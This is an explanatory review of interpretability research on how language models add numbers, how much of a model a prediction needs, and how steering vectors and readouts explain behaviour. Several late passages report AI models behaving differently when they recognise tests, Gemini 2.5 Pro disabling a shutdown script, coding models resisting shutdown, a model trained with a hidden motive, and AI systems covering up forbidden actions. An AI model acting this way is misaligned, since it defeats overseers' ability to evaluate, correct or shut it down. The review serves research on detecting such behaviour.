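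When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the estimate of the size hardly changed, but Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit one would expect from adding 9 and 9. However, suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the exact digits may not mean much.

The features for combinations of digits act as a memorised addition table. The graph needs this intermediate step because no single transcoder feature that reads the two numbers directly can detect "the sum is 5". Suppose the weighted sum of such a feature passes the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these problems give the feature the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 do, so at least one of the second pair must also pass the threshold, although neither adds up to 5. Even a tidy method of addition would therefore look fragmented in the graph.

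When someone asked Haiku how it got 95, it gave the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same two paths as before. The model can learn to explain addition by imitating human explanations in its training text, without adding that way itself.

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that don't look like sums. It helps Haiku predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model seems to reuse this entry in its addition table wherever it is needed.

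### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and began with how the models represent a number. In GPT-J, parts of the signal repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, while another part grows steadily. They also included a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. A path that circles while it rises is a helix, and theirs combines four circles with one line:

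helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with one cosine and one sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C converts these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. On each circle, a number has an angle, and the model could add two numbers by adding their angles:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
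| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Close to 95 |

This is the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J carries it out in four steps:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's own position.
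2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. MLP blocks 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert that helix into logits.

To test the representation, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number, then patched in the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real signal and 3.1 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order didn't work. The helix for the sum also fitted the signal at the last position well. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted curves of the same four periods, about three quarters of the performance remained.

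The evidence is weakest for step 3, which is the actual addition. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in this identity:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) · cos(b) − sin(a) · sin(b)

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses such identities but couldn't isolate the computation. The helix for the sum also fit less well in Llama3.1-8B. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix preserved less of the signal's effect than a standard statistical summary of the same size. They acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses for addition.

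GPT-J's mistakes fit this account, but they also fit a bag of heuristics. Among its wrong numerical answers, 46% were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. Answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common on problems that required a carry, which suggests that forgetting to carry doesn't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last step, where neurons promote numbers at regular intervals, often of ten, and so can also promote numbers ten above or below the right answer. In the worked example, a bag of heuristics makes the same mistake when one rule fails.

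### One mechanism at two levels

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, the circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the circle with period 100 gives the approximate size. A neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account and part of the Clock algorithm in the other. The knockout tests can't distinguish the two accounts, because removing that neuron should do most harm to sums ending in 5 under either account.

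Even the three rules in the worked example are more closely related than they look. A number that ends in 5 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 must be 5, 35, 65, 95, 125 and so on, and of these only 95 falls in the range. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that remainders narrow down a number in this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds an approximate version of this in small networks, including some that earlier researchers had assigned to two different algorithms, the Clock and the "Pizza". A single algorithm can also combine many weak votes. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), two-layer networks add by a kind of majority vote among periodic signals.

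Researchers still disagree about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of a more complex mechanism. Anthropic's researchers also found important features in Haiku that circles don't describe well, such as one for numbers that start with 9. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests another compromise, in which heuristic neurons belong to separate circuits for each digit, but its evidence is a small, informal look at activation patterns.

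*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best link between the two accounts. It traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, both for ordinary sums and for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the block instead reduced it only to 86%.

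The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own. For example, one with a period of 5 combines a signal for hours divisible by 5 with a signal for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. But each neuron's output also works like an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the correct remainder.

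This partly fills the gap in step 3. A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each sum responds to a different number on questions about months, weekdays and hours, which would give the model a way to multiply signals from the two numbers. But on ordinary addition problems, both weighted sums respond to both numbers, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the trigonometric identity.

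Feucht and colleagues also found that the model computes the sum before it works out the month. August is the eighth month, so for six months after August the sum is 6 + 8 = 14, which wraps around to February. When they patched the relevant part of the signal from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. A set of rules that led straight from "six" and "August" to "February" would not need to represent 14.

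### Longer sums and other formats

Nikankin and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models that read and write one digit at a time. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies one such model, Qwen3-4B, as it adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for any carry from columns it hasn't written yet.

Wen and colleagues propose that Qwen estimates a "carry potential". In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the whole part, 1, is the carry. If the model's estimate is noisy, most of its mistakes should occur when the potential is close to a whole number, since 0.98 can easily become 1.02. The model's errors followed this pattern. On this view, Qwen has one procedure with an imprecise step, which resembles Haiku's approximate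 path more than the school method. But most of the evidence comes from how signals are arranged in the last layer, and reading a quantity from those signals doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Two results suggest that models don't use a new set of rules for every format. Rai and colleagues found that addition circuits transferred between most of the variants they tried. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found a compact set of heuristic neurons shared across symbols, Python code and word problems in each of three Llama models.

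These arithmetic results all come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Nikankin and colleagues' older tests include Llama3-70B, where removing the heuristics that applied to a problem again hurt performance more than removing others. That extends the knockout result to a larger model but doesn't show whether that model's heuristics form one algorithm.

### How to tell a bag from an algorithm in pieces

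A good fit to the model's answers can't show whether the model uses many rules of thumb or one algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about a related task, and adds that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. An experiment can distinguish the two accounts only if they make different predictions.

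If a model first computes a sum and then uses it, changing the sum should change every later result that depends on it. Feucht and colleagues tested this by changing the circular representations in layer 18 to encode a different sum, and the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours generally changed to match. They had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal to get this effect, which suggests that other information also affects the answer.

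Removing one neuron from a group should also have different effects under the two explanations. If the neurons are independent rules, the right answer just loses some support. If they are vectors that add up to a direction, removing one changes that direction, and a researcher can calculate before running the model which wrong answers should gain support. Feucht and colleagues came close to this test when they removed the two neurons with a period of 2. Probability moved to neighbouring numbers, so the model confused odd and even answers. Removing an odd-or-even rule from a set of independent rules would have the same effect, so larger groups would provide a better test.

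For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence now favours pieces of one algorithm over many rules of thumb, at least in layer 18. The case for many rules of thumb is stronger for multiplication and division. The helix fits those operations less well, and Feucht and colleagues didn't study them.

Nikankin and colleagues' sorting procedure also needs a control. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) shows that researchers can find a carry in a small multiplication network that has one. Researchers could apply the sorting procedure to that network, or to one known to run the Clock algorithm. If most of its neurons also matched simple rules, the 91% match in Llama3-8B would not be evidence against an algorithm.

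## Behaviours without a small circuit, and other ways to explain them

The 28 neurons that add numbers in Llama are few enough to study one by one, but some behaviours may have no mechanism that compact. A model could produce an output by summing thousands of contributions, none of which matters much alone. Any small circuit would then leave out most of the mechanism.

### How much of a model one prediction needs

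In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a language model is needed to reproduce its predictions on ordinary text. They used ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 40 words each.

Their graph is finer than most graphs in earlier sections because each attention head has a separate edge for every pair of positions. One edge might represent what a certain head copies from the fifth token to the ninth. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges on a 100-token prompt, and more than 99% of them belong to attention heads.

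Patching millions of edges on thousands of passages would take too much computation, so they used a shortcut that needs only one run of the model:

1. Score each edge by the size of the signal it carries, as a share of the total size of all signals entering the same node.
2. Start at the last token in the last layer and add the incoming edge with the highest score.
3. Treat the edges entering any newly reached node as candidates too. Keep adding the best candidate until the subgraph reaches a chosen size.
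4. Set all other edges to zero, run the model and compare its predictions with the originals.

They measured the difference between the two sets of predictions by total variation distance:

δ = ½ · Σ |P(t) − P̂(t)|, summed over all possible next tokens t

Here P(t) is the full model's probability for token t and P̂(t) is the subgraph's. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the subgraph gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2. The distance is at most 1, and very unlikely tokens can't dominate it as they can with KL divergence.

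The second column below uses the 5-million-edge example to show what the percentages mean.

| Share of edges kept | Edges in the example | What the subgraph reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% | Under 500 | Very little |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | The most likely token |
| 1% | 50,000 | The top 40% to 60% of the probability |
| Over 1% | Over 50,000 | The rest, with slowly diminishing error |

Kervadec and colleagues divide this into two phases. In the "construction phase", from 0.01% to 1% of the edges, each addition improves the prediction a lot. In the "refinement phase", above 1%, the gains are small, and reproducing much more than 60% of the probability takes about ten times as many edges. Most edges in the 0.1% subgraph come from early layers, while later additions increasingly come from attention heads in late layers.

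The 0.1% subgraph isn't a circuit for any particular behaviour. Subgraphs of this size for two random passages shared about half of their components, by Jaccard overlap, so much of each one is probably general machinery for predicting text. Although 0.1% is a small share of the network, the subgraph still has 5,000 edges, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

### Which inputs need more

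To compare inputs, the researchers plotted error against subgraph size for each passage and measured the area under the curve. A large area means the error stays high until the subgraph contains many edges. Passages with a large area in one model tended to have a large area in the others, with an average correlation of 0.52 between models.

Passages needed more computation when the model's most likely next word was rare, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.45 in magnitude. They also needed more when the model was less certain, but this correlation averaged only 0.22, so uncertainty accounts for about 5% of the variation. Part of this weak correlation could come from how computation was measured, because the subgraph has to match the probabilities of many tokens when the model is unsure, but only has to get one token right when the model is almost certain.

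### What a failed search can prove

A subgraph found this way may be larger than the smallest adequate one, as Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge. If the search returns a subgraph with 50,000 edges, a better search might find an adequate one with 500.

The shortcut can make the search include unnecessary edges. In an invented example, three edges enter a node. Two carry large signals, +5 and −5, which cancel out, and the third carries the 0.5 that determines the answer. Scored by size, the first two get 48% each and the third gets 5%, so the search adds both large edges before the third, which alone would have given the same total.

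The test is also harder than most circuit tests because the subgraph has to reproduce the whole prediction with everything else set to zero. It therefore needs the parts that handle grammar and topic as well as those that choose between two answers. A test with clean and corrupted prompts keeps whatever the prompts have in common, so the circuit doesn't need the parts that compute it. This helps explain how Edge Pruning could find a working circuit in CodeLlama-13B with about 0.03% of the edges, although the two graphs define edges differently.

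Proving that a behaviour has no small circuit requires showing that every small subgraph fails to reproduce it. Adolfi and colleagues' results suggest that this is infeasible for large networks in general. Finding a small circuit also wouldn't show that the full model relies on that circuit alone, because the model may spread the same work over many redundant parts.

Researchers could get weaker evidence that no small circuit exists by planting circuits of known size in models of similar complexity and checking that their search finds them. If several searches that reliably pass this test find nothing small for a natural behaviour, the behaviour probably depends on many parts. Kervadec and colleagues' search did better than random selection, but that doesn't show how close it comes to finding the smallest subgraph. Their results are good evidence that a small part of a model can predict the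 most likely token, but little evidence that the remaining computation has no compact description.

### The shape of a representation

Researchers can explain some behaviours without listing the parts that produce them. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark described the geometry of a model's activations by fitting a helix to its representations of numbers.

Such a description allows precise predictions. For example, changing the sum from 95 to 96 should require rotating the signal by 180° on the circle with period 2, 72° on the circle with period 5, 36° on the circle with period 10 and 3.6° on the circle with period 100. When Feucht and colleagues made amplified changes to such signals in Llama, the changes generally had the predicted effect. In October 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also reported geometric structure behind how a model performs a counting task.

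The geometry doesn't explain which parts carry out the rotation, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate.

### Directions that carry a trait

A single direction in the residual stream can sometimes control a broad trait, such as whether a model refuses requests. Researchers can find such a direction by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt. The result is called a steering vector because adding or subtracting it while the model runs can change the behaviour.

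*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of prompts, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

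If the direction represents awareness of being tested, then weakening it should make the model behave more as it would in normal use. The 8% supports this but doesn't prove it. The direction could also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it might then cause bad behaviour that the model would never otherwise show. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is unlikely.

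The vector also doesn't show what in the prompt made the model suspect a test, or how that suspicion changed its choice. Answering those questions requires finding which parts of the model write the direction and which read it. Knowing what reads it is also useful in practice, because Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing the feature will steer the model.

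OpenAI researchers looked for many directions at once. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers that a misaligned model had given to the same prompts. They then selected the 100 sparse autoencoder features whose estimated effects differed most between the aligned and misaligned answers. Many were related to misalignment, with labels such as "fraudulent" and "hacker". A feature can differ between aligned and misaligned answers without causing the difference, so they measured causal effects separately.

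### Readouts of intermediate concepts

A third approach is to describe in words what a model represents partway through its computation. On the Dallas question, for example, an ideal readout from the middle layers would include "Texas", even though the model never writes that word.

In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a layer's signal into words. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how a small change in each number of one signal affects each number of a later signal. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the average to make the translation. Anthropic has also described what it calls a "global workspace" in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in the output.

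The averaging is also a problem because some positions contribute very noisy gradients. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar signals at each layer and calculates a separate Jacobian for each group. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning more reliably than the original.

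A good readout predicts that changing "Texas" to "California" in the middle of the computation will change the final answer. The readout alone can't show that the model uses the concept, or which heads and neurons produced it.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give longer readouts. One network describes a signal in words, a second tries to reconstruct the signal from the description, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, NLAs detected awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. On seven of these, the model never mentioned a test in its output. NLAs also registered 4% on control conversations, so results just above 5% may be noise.

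Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes another test, on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which led it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports that AI agents found the root cause more effectively with NLAs than with the alternatives, and could do so without seeing the training data. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of such work, points out that nobody can trace which part of a signal led to a given description. The network that writes the descriptions can also describe thoughts the model didn't have.

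### Causes in the training data

Some behaviours can be explained by something outside the model, such as its training data. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that NLAs helped trace these replies to malformed examples in the data used for fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's general training.

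If this explanation is right, the Russian replies will disappear once someone fixes the examples and retrains the model. That may be all a developer needs to know. But it doesn't explain what computation leads the model to answer a particular prompt in Russian, or why a few bad examples affected other conversations.

Knowing the training data can also give a false impression of what the model learned. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who looked only at the training data and the test scores could easily miss this.

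### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in a post that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judges its methods by measurable results on related tasks. Arthur Conmy, who helped develop ACDC and EAP, co-wrote the post.

Nanda and colleagues give several reasons. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own, and most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. Sparse autoencoders still leave substantial errors, and models compensate for ablated parts. Newer models also do things that are more important to understand, such as deceiving people and recognising when they are being tested.

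They also found that simple methods often worked. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team didn't need to look inside the model. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt, so this explanation may not cover every model.

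Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

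One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these actions.

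### Absence of circuits or a better use of time

Neither team claims that circuits don't exist. Nanda and colleagues write that they can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed, and that it should continue as one bet among several. Their argument is about what an additional researcher should do now. It depends partly on how soon they expect very powerful AI, because they particularly value work that produces results within two to five years. Someone who expected very powerful AI to be thirty years away could accept all their evidence and still choose to reverse-engineer networks.

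Some of their evidence bears on whether models have a compact mechanism, but it is mixed. Sparse autoencoders consistently leave some reconstruction error, which could mean that part of the computation has no simple description. Yet larger autoencoders find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so at least some of that error is structure the smaller ones missed.

They guess that networks contain clear structure that drives the main features of behaviour, plus a long tail of messier heuristics. Kervadec and colleagues' two phases look similar, with a small core followed by many minor refinements. But their search measures the size of signals, not whether a person could understand them, so it can't confirm that the tail is messy.

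Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, has been more pessimistic elsewhere. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. This is an informed forecast about what researchers can achieve, and a mechanism could exist even if no one can work it out.

### The case for continuing

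Cammarata's evidence that neurons can be interpreted is one reason to continue circuit research. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata also expects AI agents to run far more experiments than people could. The work has attracted commercial interest, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, where Cammarata works.

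If a model does something catastrophic on one prompt in 10 million, a test with a million random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A steering vector or a readout can't help much if nobody has seen the behaviour or knows what to look for. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such risks. Its researchers would detect structure as a model learns it, use that structure to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. This is still a plan, and it is as ambitious as complete reverse-engineering, but it requires an accurate probability rather than a circuit that a person can read.

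Others object to judging research by its immediate usefulness. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers to make such predictions steers them away from important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on every task, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it led to understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that open-ended research sometimes produces breakthroughs, but think it already attracts too many researchers. They also count a successful prediction about a model's behaviour as a measurable result, which leaves room for work on mechanisms.

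### What counts as a circuit

The dispute is harder to settle because researchers don't agree on what a circuit is. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) began with the idea that circuits compete during training, and that training keeps the useful ones much as natural selection keeps useful traits. But the theory's predictions varied greatly depending on exactly how a circuit and its environment were defined, and the obvious definitions seemed inconsistent. CarolusRenniusVitellius concluded that these definitions, which had seemed like details, were the main problem, and that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of.

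The essay tentatively suggests looking for parts that training selects together. This could give different answers from the tests in earlier sections. For example, a completeness test requires a circuit to include both of two redundant routes, while the new definition would include both only if they developed together during training.

A vague definition also makes it impossible to test the claim that a behaviour has no circuit, because a critic can always propose another kind of node or a looser standard of faithfulness. A more specific claim would be that no subgraph with fewer than 500 edges comes within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the model's predictions on a given set of prompts when the signals on all other edges are replaced with their averages. Nobody could prove this for a large model by checking every subgraph, but a single counterexample would refute it.
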